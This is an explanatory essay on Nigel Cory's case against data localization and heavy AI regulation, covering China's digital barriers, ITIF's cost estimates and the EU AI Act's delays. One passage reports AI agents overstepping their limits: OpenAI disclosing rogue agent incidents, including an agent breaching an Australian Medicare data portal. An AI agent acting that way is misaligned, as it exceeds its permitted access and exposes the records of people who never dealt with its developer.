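# Nigel Cory's case for free data flows, digital trade rules and light AI regulation

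## Nigel Cory and his argument about digital trade and China

Nigel Cory is a trade policy analyst and former Australian diplomat who argues that governments slow innovation when they stop data from crossing their borders. He believes many such rules act as trade barriers, whatever their stated purpose, and cause American technology firms to lose customers, some of them to Chinese firms. He has made this argument to US congressional committees and recently extended it to laws on artificial intelligence. He writes about market access, not the safety of AI systems.

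Suppose a bakery in Lyon subscribes to an American firm's accounting program. Each evening the program sends the day's sales to a data centre in Virginia, and the updated accounts come back. The movement of those records is a cross-border data flow. The subscription is digital trade, which *Written Testimony of Nigel Cory* (Cory, 2026) defines as the transfer of data, products or services across borders by electronic means. If France required the American firm to keep the records on a machine in France, that would be data localization. Analysts speak of "de facto" localization when the law permits transfers but makes them so costly or uncertain that firms store the data locally to be safe.

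### Career and backers

In *Crowell & Moring International Hires IT Foundation Leader* (Rodgers, 2024), Cory explains that his parents farmed in the Australian outback and exported everything they grew, which turned his attention overseas. According to Crowell & Moring's *Nigel Cory*, he worked for Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade from 2006 to 2013. He was posted to Malaysia and Afghanistan and worked for a time on G20 economic issues. He then researched Southeast Asia at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In 2015 he joined the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, where he became associate director for trade policy.

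He no longer holds that post. Crowell & Moring (2024) announced on 14 August 2024 that he had joined its advisory affiliate as a director. The affiliate became Crowell Global Advisors that October. Since 2023 he has also been a nonresident fellow of the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), a research institute. He still has some connection to ITIF. ITIF's *Nigel Cory* describes him as a former associate director but lists an April 2026 article on Japan's draft code for AI and intellectual property.

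Both employers have a stake in the questions he writes about. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists donors that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, as well as drug makers, telecoms companies and a few family foundations. The list gives no amounts and covers a recent year, so it doesn't show who paid for his work at the time. Crowell Global Advisors is a consultancy with clients in healthcare, digital technology and manufacturing, according to Crowell & Moring's *C&M International To Become Crowell Global Advisors* (2024). Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Global Advisors* says that the consultancy helps to "shape policy" on their behalf. The parent law firm, Crowell & Moring, also advises Chinese companies on their investments abroad. These ties don't refute Cory's arguments, but they are a reason to look closely at his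 numbers, since his estimates of what China's restrictions cost concern Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and all three, Google through its parent Alphabet, appear on ITIF's current list.

### From market size to research

On 13 January 2026 Cory testified to the trade subcommittee of the House Committee on Ways and Means. His argument starts from the fact that digital products are expensive to create and almost free to copy. If a program cost $100 million to write and nothing to copy, and sold for $20, the firm would lose $80 million with one million customers. With ten million, it would make $100 million, which it could spend on the next program. Foreign customers therefore matter far more to a software firm than to a cement maker, whose costs rise with every bag.

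A trade barrier then removes customers and, where the firm can still enter, adds a fixed cost for each country, such as a local data centre or a separate certificate. Cory likens this to "a tax on scale and an uncertainty shock to investment". He adds that an AI firm that must keep each country's data apart has less varied data to train on and can run fewer rounds of testing.

The last step of Cory's argument concerns China. In earlier testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Testimony of Nigel Cory* (2020), he reasoned that global sales are largely fixed, so any sales a state-backed rival gains come from its competitors, and that profits fall faster than sales. If a rival takes four million of the invented firm's ten million customers, for example, revenue drops by 40 percent but the surplus drops by 80 percent, from $100 million to $20 million. Meanwhile, the rival has money to develop the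 next generation of products.

The arithmetic is sound, but some of the other premises are doubtful. Cory himself stressed in his House testimony how quickly digital trade is growing, and in a growing market Chinese firms can gain sales without American firms losing them. Firms can also pay extra profit to shareholders instead of spending it on research. Cory points out that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Apple and Microsoft together spent $229 billion on research and development in the year to April 2024. This shows that firms with global sales do a great deal of research, but not how much less they would do if one more country closed its market. He also says that "the sector" funded 76 percent of American research in 2022, but that figure is the share funded by all American businesses, including drug companies and carmakers.

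Research that Cory (2021) cites in his testimony on China's cloud market also complicates his argument. In that research, innovation follows an inverted U, suffering when there is too much competition or too little. Cory uses this finding against subsidised Chinese entrants. But a few American firms already lead the world market for cloud services, and by the same reasoning a new rival might push them to innovate more. That depends on whether the industry currently has too much competition or too little, an empirical question that the testimony does not settle.

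Cory's House testimony relies heavily on two figures. The first is that $730 billion of the $1.153 trillion of services that the United States exported in 2024 was "digitally delivered", with a surplus of $282 billion. The official table he cites counts digitally *deliverable* services, which could be delivered over a network whether or not they were. These include finance, consultancy and licence fees as well as software. The figure shows that digital rules could affect a large part of American trade, but it does not measure the technology industry or estimate lost exports. An essay he wrote in 2025 puts comparable exports at $626 billion for 2022, so they appear to have kept growing while barriers spread. These totals cannot show whether exports would have grown faster without the barriers.

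Cory's second figure is about price. He writes that Chinese cloud providers compete through "deep discounting (50-80 percent of U.S. providers)". This could mean that if an American firm charges $100 for a service, a Chinese one charges $20 to $50, or that it charges $50 to $80. Cory gives no source for the range. Even the larger discount would not be enough to show subsidy, because thin margins or cheaper engineers would also lower prices.

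### China as protectionist and as competitor

Cory regards China as the world's leading practitioner of digital protectionism, his term for domestic digital rules that favour local firms or state control over foreign suppliers. He sees the European Union as the other main source of rules that third countries copy. His 2020 Senate testimony focuses on censorship. The Great Firewall, which filters Chinese users' access to the global internet, blocks Google, Facebook, YouTube and thousands of other sites. China also imposes licensing rules, caps foreign ownership and reviews films and games unpredictably. Cory grants that the main motive may be political and that protecting local companies may be a side benefit. The authorities can also relax controls that hurt Chinese industry. In January 2013 they blocked GitHub, an American site where programmers share code, and lifted the block two days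 later, after a public complaint by Kai-Fu Lee, Google's former head in China, had spread widely.

ITIF estimates that Google lost $32.5 billion in search revenue in China from 2013 to 2019, a figure Cory presented to the Senate. The estimate assumes that Google would have kept the 37 percent of the Chinese search market it held in 2010, when it chose to withdraw its search engine, and that revenue is proportional to searches. A second estimate, which assumes Google would have gained market share as it did in South Korea, is $61.3 billion. Cory concedes that nobody can know how the market would have divided, since China's internet developed largely without American firms. The estimates are best treated as a rough indication of how much revenue was at stake.

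From this he concluded that American firms should sell in China even under censorship, a position many human rights advocates reject. He argues that Chinese users will face a censored internet in any case, and that a boycott merely leaves the revenue to Baidu, the main Chinese search company. He addresses whether users would be better off, but not the objection that the American firm would itself be doing the censoring. He himself mentions five notices in 2019 in which China's Ministry of Public Security asked GitHub to take down material on the religious group Falun Gong.

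China restricts foreign providers of cloud computing, the renting of storage and processing power over the internet, through the way it classifies the service. When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, it promised to open "computer and related services" to foreigners. But Cory told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that 2015 regulations classified cloud services as telecommunications, which China had kept more freedom to restrict. Foreign providers then had to work through a Chinese partner, and a 2016 notice limited them to "technical assistance" and barred them from signing contracts with customers. He argues that this led American companies to help train their future competitors.

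ITIF estimated the cost to Amazon and Microsoft at $1.6 billion over 2017 and 2018 and called this figure conservative, though it was the higher of two estimates. The lower estimate, about $656 million, is how much more the companies would have earned if their share in China had matched their share in the Asia-Pacific region as a whole. The higher one uses their share in the region excluding China. Excluding China is reasonable because its restrictions lower the regional average, but doing so also assumes that Alibaba would have been no harder to beat at home than rivals elsewhere.

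Cory's newer work looks at third countries. His 2022 chapter for NBR, *Writing the Rules*, examines China's attempt to change the norms of digital governance. Cory and Sinha (2025), in *The Case for U.S. Leadership on Global Data Governance*, describe the doctrine behind that attempt, "cyber sovereignty", under which a government may do whatever it thinks necessary with data. Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, covers the World Data Organization, which held its founding assembly on 30 March 2026, will be based in Beijing and has more than 200 members from over 40 countries. It cannot issue binding rules. Cory expects it to work through standards and coalitions, though he acknowledges that it may come to nothing, like a Chinese initiative on data flows announced in 2024.

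Cory cites a Bain & Company estimate that Chinese platforms held about half of the e-commerce market across Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines in 2024. Data localization rules can even help Chinese cloud firms. American providers serve many countries from central systems and lobby against these rules, while a manager at Alibaba Cloud called India's move towards them "a big opportunity". Cory's security concern is that Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services, with no independent court to refuse a request and no duty to disclose one. The CLOUD Act of 2018 also lets American authorities demand data that American firms hold abroad, but Cory says those demands go through courts and appear in companies' transparency reports.

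Cory cites the legal translator Jeremy Daum, who doubts that the intelligence law was meant to compel active spying. Cory also concedes that public evidence cannot show whether Beijing intends to gather foreign data or merely could. The possibility alone is a fair reason for a ministry to keep health records off a Chinese cloud, but it is weaker support for the claim in the same testimony that Beijing's strategy appears to be to restrict the outflow of data and expand the inflow.

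China is also an awkward case for Cory's general theory. If data restrictions hold back innovation, the country with the most restrictions ought to be falling behind. Cory does find that restrictions do some harm inside China. The state has promoted exchanges where firms can trade data, but he reports that volumes remain marginal, partly because security rules obstruct the circulation of data that the exchanges are meant to create. Yet he also describes Chinese cloud and AI firms as increasingly capable. Both observations can be true if a protected home market of over a billion people offers enough scale by itself. In that case, protection may benefit China and still be a mistake for Vietnam or Belgium, which is a narrower conclusion than he usually draws.

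### American restrictions in China's name

Cory also criticizes US policy. In his 2021 testimony, he opposed a US order that would have made cloud companies verify their customers' identities and keep records of names, payments and internet addresses to deter foreign hackers. He warned that customers already nervous about American surveillance might move to Alibaba. He repeated the objection in April 2024 in comments on a proposed Commerce Department rule. The same month, in a piece that ITIF lists as *If China Is Weaponizing Access to U.S. Data, We Need to See the Evidence*, he cautioned against security measures that would damage ordinary data flows. In July he argued that barring American firms from working on RISC-V, a chip design standard that anyone may use, could weaken them and benefit China.

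In their 2025 essay, by contrast, Cory and Sinha want the United States and its partners to develop tools that keep sensitive data out of "untrustworthy jurisdictions". They cite the Justice Department's programme restricting bulk transfers of Americans' personal data to countries such as China as an instructive example, though they admit that Washington has adopted elements of China's restrictive approach.

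Much of Cory's argument follows a working rule that a restriction should be narrow, should be based on a country's legal safeguards, and should leave ordinary commerce alone. His model in the 2026 commission testimony is the US rule on Chinese software in connected cars, which officials narrowed during drafting to the core control systems. But his burden of proof has changed. In 2024 he asked to see evidence that China was weaponizing American data; by 2026 he held that the opacity of Chinese law was "itself the problem", whether or not anyone could document misuse. That position is defensible, but the officials he criticised could have taken it too. One of his proposals also falls outside the rule. In 2021 he urged Washington to shut Chinese cloud firms out of the American market until China opened its own. This would be trade retaliation, and he acknowledged that the firms' small American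 sales would limit its effect.

### Chinese models that anyone can download

In his 2026 commission testimony, Cory also discusses China's strategy of open AI models, which are a harder case for his argument than cloud services. Companies can download the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and run the models on their own servers, whether in the United States or China.

If an American company chose one of these models over an American product, an American supplier would lose a customer at home, where no foreign localization rule holds it back. Cory's usual remedy, removing barriers abroad, would not prevent this. His security argument also applies less well when a company runs the model on its own machines, because its customers' data need not pass to a Chinese firm with a duty to assist Chinese intelligence. Other risks remain, such as hidden flaws in the model and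 dependence on its maker.

Free downloads also weaken the link between sales and research, since a developer earns nothing directly from a copy that someone else runs. A commission working paper that Cory cites describes another way to improve models, in which open models spread cheaply through Chinese factories and the data those factories generate improve the next models. He adds that Chinese labs have used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers in bulk and train their own models on them, a practice known as distillation. If distillation accounts for much of their progress, the labs have gained part of the benefit of American research without paying its fixed cost. But they did so through services that American companies sell across borders, and freer data flows would not have stopped them.

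## What restricting data flows costs, in trade and in AI

### Counting the restrictions

Cory's evidence that data localization is spreading comes from two ITIF lists of rules in force, the first in *Cross-Border Data Flows* (Cory 2017) and an update in *How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally, What They Cost* (Cory and Dascoli 2021). By ITIF's count, 35 countries had 67 measures in 2017, and 62 countries had 144 in 2021. Of the 144 measures, China had 29, India 12, Russia 9 and Turkey 7. Cory still used the 2021 total in his House testimony of January 2026.

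The measures vary widely in severity. Some laws only require firms to keep a copy of the data in the country and let them send another copy anywhere. Others forbid transfers outright, or use licences to keep foreign firms from handling local data. Each counts as one measure, so China's Cybersecurity Law counts as much as a Belgian rule that a company must keep its shareholder register at its office. The 2021 list includes British health service guidance that discourages storing patient data abroad but does not forbid it. Later laws have replaced some of the Chinese rules on the list.

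Part of the growth also comes from better searching. Eighteen of the 62 jurisdictions are counted only because of laws that predate the 2017 list but are missing from it, such as a 1972 Italian decree on tax records and a 1993 Monaco privacy law. Without those eighteen, the increase is nine jurisdictions rather than 27. Most of the eighteen are counted because of privacy laws that allow transfers with consent or a regulator's approval. Whether such a law keeps data in the country depends on how strictly officials apply it.

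Restrictions on data flows are spreading, but "more than doubled in four years" overstates the pace. Turkey alone adopted four explicit localization rules between 2018 and 2020. The OECD used a narrower definition and found 100 measures in 40 countries in early 2023, more than half of them less than ten years old.

### Why governments want data at home

Governments most often justify data localization on grounds of privacy and security. Cory replies that security depends on controls such as encryption and staff training, not on where data is stored. Cory and Dascoli write that a secure server in Malaysia is no different from one in the United Kingdom. They note that hackers broke into the US Office of Personnel Management, which kept its records on government servers in the United States. Localization can weaken security by making it harder for firms to compare attacks across countries and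 to split data among several data centres. A bank also cannot escape a country's privacy law by moving its records abroad, because the regulator can still fine its branches in that country.

This argument is strong when the threat is hackers but weaker when it is a government, because where a company keeps data helps to determine whose police and courts can demand it. Cory relies on the same point when he warns against Chinese cloud services. Encryption solves the problem for stored files if only the customer holds the key, but a service such as the Lyon bakery's accounting program usually has to read the data to work.

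Localization is a poor way to keep data from foreign governments, though. Under the CLOUD Act, American authorities could still demand data from an American company's Paris data centre, even if a French rule required the data to be stored there. To prevent this, a government would have to restrict who owns the service, which would cost much more.

Police and financial regulators have a more practical complaint, that evidence held abroad is hard to get. They normally request it under a mutual legal assistance treaty, and Cory and Dascoli concede that this system works badly. The United States can take up to 10 months to answer, some countries take years, and Russia often does not reply. Cory and Dascoli blame part of India's trouble on incomplete and badly drafted requests. They would like more agreements under the CLOUD Act, which let police in one country request data directly from a company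 in the other. But the United States offers these only to governments it thinks respect human rights and the rule of law, and when the report appeared only Britain had one.

A government without such an agreement can more easily compel a company that has local staff and a local server. Much of that leverage comes from the staff, whom a court can summon, so requiring a local office might provide most of it without confining the data. Cory acknowledges that a country can enforce its laws against a foreign website with no local presence only by blocking it. The same leverage helps censors, and Cory and Dascoli argue that surveillance is often the real purpose of confining data in authoritarian states.

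Some governments also fear sanctions. Russia began requiring local processing of card payments in 2014, after Visa and Mastercard stopped serving Crimea. Cory and Dascoli called the danger "largely hypothetical" for most countries but noted that Russia was an exception. When the two companies suspended their Russian business in March 2022, cards that Russian banks had already issued kept working inside Russia because a domestic system processed the payments. The policy worked as Russia intended, but few other governments have reason to expect such a suspension.

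The hope of attracting jobs is the weakest reason for restricting data flows. Cory cites a $1 billion Apple data centre in North Carolina that created 50 full-time jobs and about 250 supporting ones. Meanwhile, every local firm that rents computing power may pay more. In a 2015 study Cory cites, the security company Leviathan calculated that Brazilian firms confined to local data centres would pay on average 54 percent more than the lowest price in the world. That is an upper bound on the increase, since not every firm was paying the lowest price to begin with.

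### The 2021 model

Cory and Dascoli also estimate, in their work for ITIF, that a one-point rise in a country's data restrictiveness index cuts its "gross output traded" by 7 percent and its productivity by 2.9 percent over five years, and raises prices by 1.5 percent. The IT Industry Council, a trade association, paid for part of the work.

The index runs from 0 to 6 and averages several of the OECD's indicators of market regulation. Since some industries use more data than others, the authors multiply a country's index by each industry's "data intensity", the logarithm of what American firms in that industry spent on software per worker in 2013. They then test whether this product predicts the industry's results a year later, in 28 OECD countries:

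ln(result) = constant + θ × (index × data intensity, one year earlier) + country-year effects + industry-year effects + error

The country-year effects remove anything that affects all of a country's industries at once, such as a recession, and the industry-year effects remove anything that affects one industry in every country. θ is the coefficient of interest. The p-value is the chance of finding a coefficient at least this far from zero if there were no real relationship.

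| Result | Coefficient θ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gross output | −0.073 | 0.00005 |
| Productivity | −0.029 | 0.0009 |
| Prices | +0.014 | 0.063 |

A coefficient of −0.073 on a logarithm means a fall of 7.05 percent for each one-point rise in the index. China's index rose by 0.25, from 3.88 in 2013 to 4.13 in 2018, and 0.25 times 7.05 percent is about 1.76 percent, which the report gives as 1.7. South Africa's index rose by 1.30, and the same calculation gives a loss of 9.1 percent.

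The coefficient gives the effect of one more unit of the *product*, but this calculation treats it as the effect of one more point on the index. In an industry with a data intensity of 5, about the middle of the report's chart, an extra index point adds five units to the product, so the model implies that output falls by 31 percent. Data rules are unlikely to do that much damage, and the regression has probably picked up something else. It also can't measure a national loss, because the country-year effects absorb whatever a country's industries have in common. θ shows only whether software-heavy industries do worse than the others.

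The index itself is a bigger problem, because none of its indicators is specifically about data. Up to 2013 it averages two, administrative barriers to start-ups and regulatory opacity. The 2018 index had to use five different ones, including the complexity of regulatory procedures and barriers in service sectors. *The Cost of Data Localization Policies* (Cory, Dascoli and Clay, 2022), a later ITIF study, compared the index with a weighted tally of actual localization rules. The correlation, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, was 0.16 in 2008, 0.29 in 2013 and 0.50 in 2018. The 2021 regressions use index values only up to 2013, when the match was poor.

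The rankings show the mismatch. South Africa came second of 46 countries in 2018, although the report lists only two localization measures there. Russia, with nine, came twelfth, up from 39th in 2013. A 2016 study by the think tanks CIGI and Chatham House had placed Russia above China, and Cory and Dascoli say that study's method guided their choice of indicators. The 2021 model may well show that red tape holds back industries that depend on software, which would be worth knowing, but that is different from showing what data restrictions cost.

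The country estimates have further problems. China's rise of 0.25 points comes from comparing two averages with different components, so nobody can tell how much of it reflects a change in Chinese policy. The authors also apply results from 28 developed economies to China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa. They chose these four because the index changed there in the way they expected from their own reading of the laws, so the four cannot serve as independent confirmation.

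Finally, the 7 percent figure is a claim about production, not trade, because it refers to "gross output." In EU KLEMS, the database of industry accounts behind the figure, that term means everything an industry produces, including goods that other firms use up in their own production, whether the buyer is at home or abroad. It includes a haircut in Lyon but not an imported phone.

### Other estimates

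The 2022 study is a better test. Instead of using the OECD indicators, Cory and colleagues scored each localization rule, giving higher scores to explicit rules and to rules covering data they consider important to the economy. Payment data has a weight of 1.25, for example, and health data 0.75. They used real trade figures for 57 economies and 23 industries between 2005 and 2020, and this time they accounted for data intensity when calculating national losses.

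For Vietnam, they expected current and planned rules to add 2.8 points to the score. Vietnam's average data intensity is 6.76, and the coefficient for trade is −0.005 (p = 0.012). Multiplying the three gives about −0.095, which means Vietnam's trade would be 9 percent lower after five years than it would be without the rules. The estimated losses are 6 percent for Bangladesh, 5.8 for Indonesia, 5.7 for Hong Kong and 3.7 for Pakistan. Hong Kong was not considering such a law, so its estimate is for a hypothetical policy. Meta helped pay for the study.

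These results still depend on weights the authors chose. The model also drops the country-year effects, so if a country's trade slowed for some other reason just as it adopted data rules, the model would count the slowdown as an effect of the rules.

In the study's appendix, a smaller sample that included China and India showed faster growth in output per hour in countries with more restrictions. Without those two, each extra point on the restriction score went with 0.7 percent lower productivity, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.094). China and India were growing fast for many reasons, so the first result hardly shows that localization helps. But they also have by far the highest scores, and a finding that reverses when they are excluded is weak evidence.

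Cory's 2017 report summarises older simulations by the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a think tank in Brussels that favours free trade. In 2014 ECIPE estimated that data rules then in force or under discussion would cost India 0.1 percent of GDP, Indonesia 0.5, China 1.1 and Vietnam 1.7. Localization across the whole economy would raise India's loss to 0.8 percent and Indonesia's to 0.7. These figures include the cost of ordinary privacy duties, such as reporting data breaches, as well as localization. A 2016 ECIPE study of 22 restrictions between EU members found that abolishing them would raise the EU's GDP by at most 0.06 percent, while stopping all data at national borders would cost the EU 0.4 percent of GDP a year.

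*Economic Implications of Data Regulation*, a report the OECD and the WTO published in February 2025, estimates that world GDP would fall by 4.5 percent if every country closed its borders to data, and rise by about 1.7 percent if all of them allowed data to flow with safeguards. It also estimates that abolishing regulation altogether would lower world GDP by nearly 1 percent, because people would trust digital services less. These estimates support Cory's case against localization and his view that privacy law and open borders can coexist, but they don't support treating every privacy rule as a cost.

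Together, these studies indicate that strict localization probably harms economies. Plausible losses from the restrictions countries actually have range from a fraction of a percent of GDP to one or two percent.

### India, Vietnam and Indonesia

India's best-known rule is a 2018 order from its central bank that firms must store payment data only in India. They may process a payment abroad, but must delete the foreign copy within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is sooner. The bank said it needed "unfettered" access to supervise payments. Cory and Dascoli object that the bank never showed that anyone had denied it access, and that firms would still have to decrypt the data for it even if the data were stored in India. They also suspect protectionism, and point out that India's richest man, who has e-commerce interests, urged the prime minister to end "data colonization" by foreign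 companies.

India has since retreated from a much broader plan, a 2019 bill that would have required firms to keep a copy of all personal data in the country. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 instead allows transfers unless the government restricts a particular destination. But rules issued in November 2025 let the government order the most important data holders to keep specified data in India, and the payments order remained in force under the new law.

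Vietnam has applied its 2018 cybersecurity law to foreign firms less strictly than the wording suggests. Under a 2022 decree, a foreign company had to store data locally only if the Ministry of Public Security ordered it to, after the company had failed to cooperate with requests for data or for the removal of content. It then had 12 months to comply. The rule therefore worked largely as a threat. Cory and colleagues think its main purpose is political control, though they note that Vietnam also wanted to defend itself against hackers backed by China. Their 9 percent estimate is based on the rules as written, so it doesn't reflect how often the ministry uses its power. Since January 2026, a separate law on personal data has required firms that send such data abroad to file a risk assessment with the authorities.

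Indonesia has both loosened and tightened its rules. In 2012 it required electronic services "for public service", a phrase officials read broadly, to keep their data in the country. A 2019 regulation let private firms store data abroad, but the communications ministry added vague approval requirements in 2020. The country's 2022 privacy law permits transfers to places with equivalent protection, and elsewhere with adequate safeguards or consent. In all three countries, foreign firms now face fewer blanket storage mandates for personal data than drafts from a few years ago proposed, but more conditions that officials can tighten at their discretion.

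### Data as an input to AI

Cory argues that AI makes data localization more harmful, because developers need data from many countries to make their systems accurate and less biased. How far this is true depends on whether the restriction affects training data, the data users generate, or access to the computers that run the model.

Much of the text that trains a large language model comes from public websites, which localization rules seldom cover. A rule that only requires a local copy does not stop training, since a developer can use the other copy. Cory's argument is much stronger for medical records, maps and recordings from cars. He notes that the rarer a disease is, the more researchers need to pool patients from different countries. Under China's 2016 mapping rules, only licensed firms could collect and process maps for self-driving cars. All 14 licence holders were Chinese, so foreign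 developers could not do this work themselves.

User data matters because developers learn from their systems' mistakes. If a hospital in Jakarta corrects an AI system's reading of a scan and the law forbids the record from leaving Indonesia, the developer cannot directly use that correction to improve the system elsewhere. The developer could train a copy of the model in Indonesia and export the changes to the model without the scans. That takes extra engineering and may not satisfy every regulator, so the system would probably still improve, but more slowly.

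Cory predicted in 2017 that patients in countries with barriers to health data would miss out on IBM's Watson, an early AI system, because IBM would not build customised hardware in every country. That premise is weaker now that firms can rent general-purpose AI chips in many places and a hospital can download an open model and run it on its own machines without sending records abroad. A restriction may still leave the hospital with a worse or more expensive choice of models.

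None of the ITIF estimates can show how much this has slowed AI. The industry figures in the 2021 model stop in 2017, and the trade figures in the 2022 study stop in 2020. Both also measure "data intensity" by spending on software, which leads the later study to rank mining and fuel above computer services. China may avoid much of the harm because it is so large, but a country of five million that stopped health data from crossing its borders would have far fewer patients with any rare disease, and its hospitals would lose more.

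## His criticism of European rules on AI, personal data and cloud services

Cory objects to the conditions a foreign supplier must meet before it can sell an AI system in the European Union, receive Europeans' personal data or host a government's files. The EU seldom orders firms to keep data on its territory, but he thinks these conditions shut out foreign firms much as data localization does. He also thinks other governments copy the conditions.

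### The 2020 submission on AI

In February 2020 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a white paper on regulating AI. It proposed that high-risk systems pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet legal requirements, before being sold. Cory responded that June in ITIF's *Response to the Public Consultation for the European Commission’s White Paper* (2020).

He begins by noting that these EU checks were designed for physical goods such as toys. A toy leaves the factory in its final form, so testing one more or less tests them all. But a developer may retrain an AI system every few weeks, so a certificate issued in March may no longer describe the system in use in June.

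He also doubted that anyone was ready to do the testing. The EU relies on "notified bodies", often private companies, that national authorities approve to assess products. When it tightened its rules on medical devices, it had too few of these bodies and too few technical standards for them to apply, and Cory expected the same shortages in AI.

Cory objected on trade grounds that notified bodies, which do the testing, had to be in the EU, and that the EU did not accept test reports from laboratories elsewhere. American developers would therefore have to pay for a second round of testing, which would keep some out of Europe and lead others to sell less there. Cory called this the same kind of localization barrier that the Commission opposes at the World Trade Organization. He also feared that testers would demand source code, and that other countries would copy the European model for less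 honest purposes. He wanted regulators to regulate how people use software rather than its algorithms, and to agree on the rules with like-minded countries first.

Cory conceded that there "may well be a role" for government-approved testing of some applications in some sectors. The remaining dispute is over which applications need testing and who may do it.

### The AI Act as passed

The AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024, requires far less outside testing than Cory feared. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and places duties on "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams and scoring credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Most other AI systems face few or no duties.

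For most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, the developer does the conformity assessment itself, under a clause reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*. But for biometrics, such as face recognition, the developer needs a notified body unless it fully applies approved European standards or specifications, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. AI inside a product that already has its own safety regime, such as a surgical robot, goes through that regime's checks. If the Lyon bakery grew into a chain and bought American software to sort job applications, the American firm would assess its own product.

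The Act also partly meets his other objections. If a developer describes in advance how a system will change as it learns, those changes do not require a new assessment. Testing bodies outside the EU can qualify if their country has an agreement with the EU, though an American laboratory would have to wait for governments to negotiate one. The high-risk list classifies systems by use, as Cory asked.

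The rules on general-purpose models, the large models behind services such as ChatGPT, depart from his advice because they apply to a model according to its capabilities, regardless of how customers use it. The member states and the European Parliament added these rules to the Commission's 2021 proposal. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. These powers give Brussels more control over American developers than the laboratory test before sale that he attacked in 2020 would have, although they do not recreate that test.

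### Missing standards and a late retreat

Cory's prediction about readiness was right. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to write standards for high-risk systems. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. The first standard, on how a developer manages quality, appeared only in October 2026.

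The gap matters because regulators presume that a firm complies with part of the law if it follows the matching harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised. Without such a standard, each firm must work out how accurate or well documented a system has to be. A face recognition company also loses its main way to assess its own compliance. Developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice, but it does not carry the same legal presumption.

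In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July, six days before many of those rules were due to apply. The rules for listed uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. In the text of the amendments, the Council of the EU blamed delays in standards and in national arrangements for assessment, which had made the burden "heavier than expected". The EU had already had to postpone its medical device deadlines in 2023, so it repeated the mistake Cory had warned it about.

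Most of the Act's duties survived. Lawmakers took machinery out of the full high-risk regime, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to add equivalent safeguards to the machinery rules. They also simplified paperwork for smaller firms and banned apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Commission's AI Office gained a larger role in enforcement. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). The delay is good evidence that the EU legislated before it could implement the rules, but not that the duties are excessive, since a sensible rule also fails if nobody has written the standards for it.

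### Were the risks overstated?

The European Commission justifies the Act by saying that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision. A rejected job applicant may be unable to tell whether the software treated her unfairly, so she cannot easily use the discrimination laws that already protect her. The Commission also argues that people will use AI more if they trust it. Another argument for the Act, which Cory's submission does not mention, is that it helps trade, because a foreign developer has to follow one European law instead of up to 27 national ones.

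In 2020 Cory replied to this kind of reasoning that the risks of bias, discrimination and exploitation were "often overstated", because market forces would stop flawed systems from spreading. A Dutch case from the same period is a fair test of that claim. The tax authority had used a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign when it checked claims for childcare benefit. Parents could not switch to another tax authority, so market forces could not correct the error. The Dutch privacy regulator fined the authority under existing privacy law, which supports Cory's view that new law was less necessary than the Commission believed, although the fine came in 2021, years after the harm.

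Market discipline is also weak when an AI system harms someone who never bought it. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In June one agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Patients whose records are in such a portal did not deal with OpenAI as customers, so they cannot punish it by switching to a competitor.

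These incidents count against relying on markets to catch AI errors in general, but they do not refute what Cory wrote about biased products, and nobody in the 2020 debate was discussing agents of this kind. The system he criticised is also poorly suited to such incidents, since a conformity assessment of hiring software would not have prevented the Australian breach. The Act's duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must assess severe risks and report serious incidents, are more relevant. Even those duties may not cover everything, because the Act exempts much of the research and testing done before a model goes on sale.

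### Sending personal data out of Europe

Cory objects to the rules on data transfers in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law since 2018. Personal data can move freely from the EU to a country with an adequacy decision, which is a finding by the European Commission that the country protects such data well enough. To send data elsewhere, a European firm usually signs a standard contract in which the recipient promises European levels of protection. The firm must also check whether the destination's laws would let the recipient keep that promise. A business such as a bakery cannot assess American surveillance law itself, so it depends on its supplier's lawyers.

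Cory and Sinha counted fifteen jurisdictions with adequacy decisions in October 2025, which they call a small and eclectic group. Eleven date from the law that preceded the GDPR, so the Commission had added only four in the GDPR's first seven years. They also report criticism that the process is opaque and inconsistent, but for this they cite a submission by ITIF, Cory's former employer.

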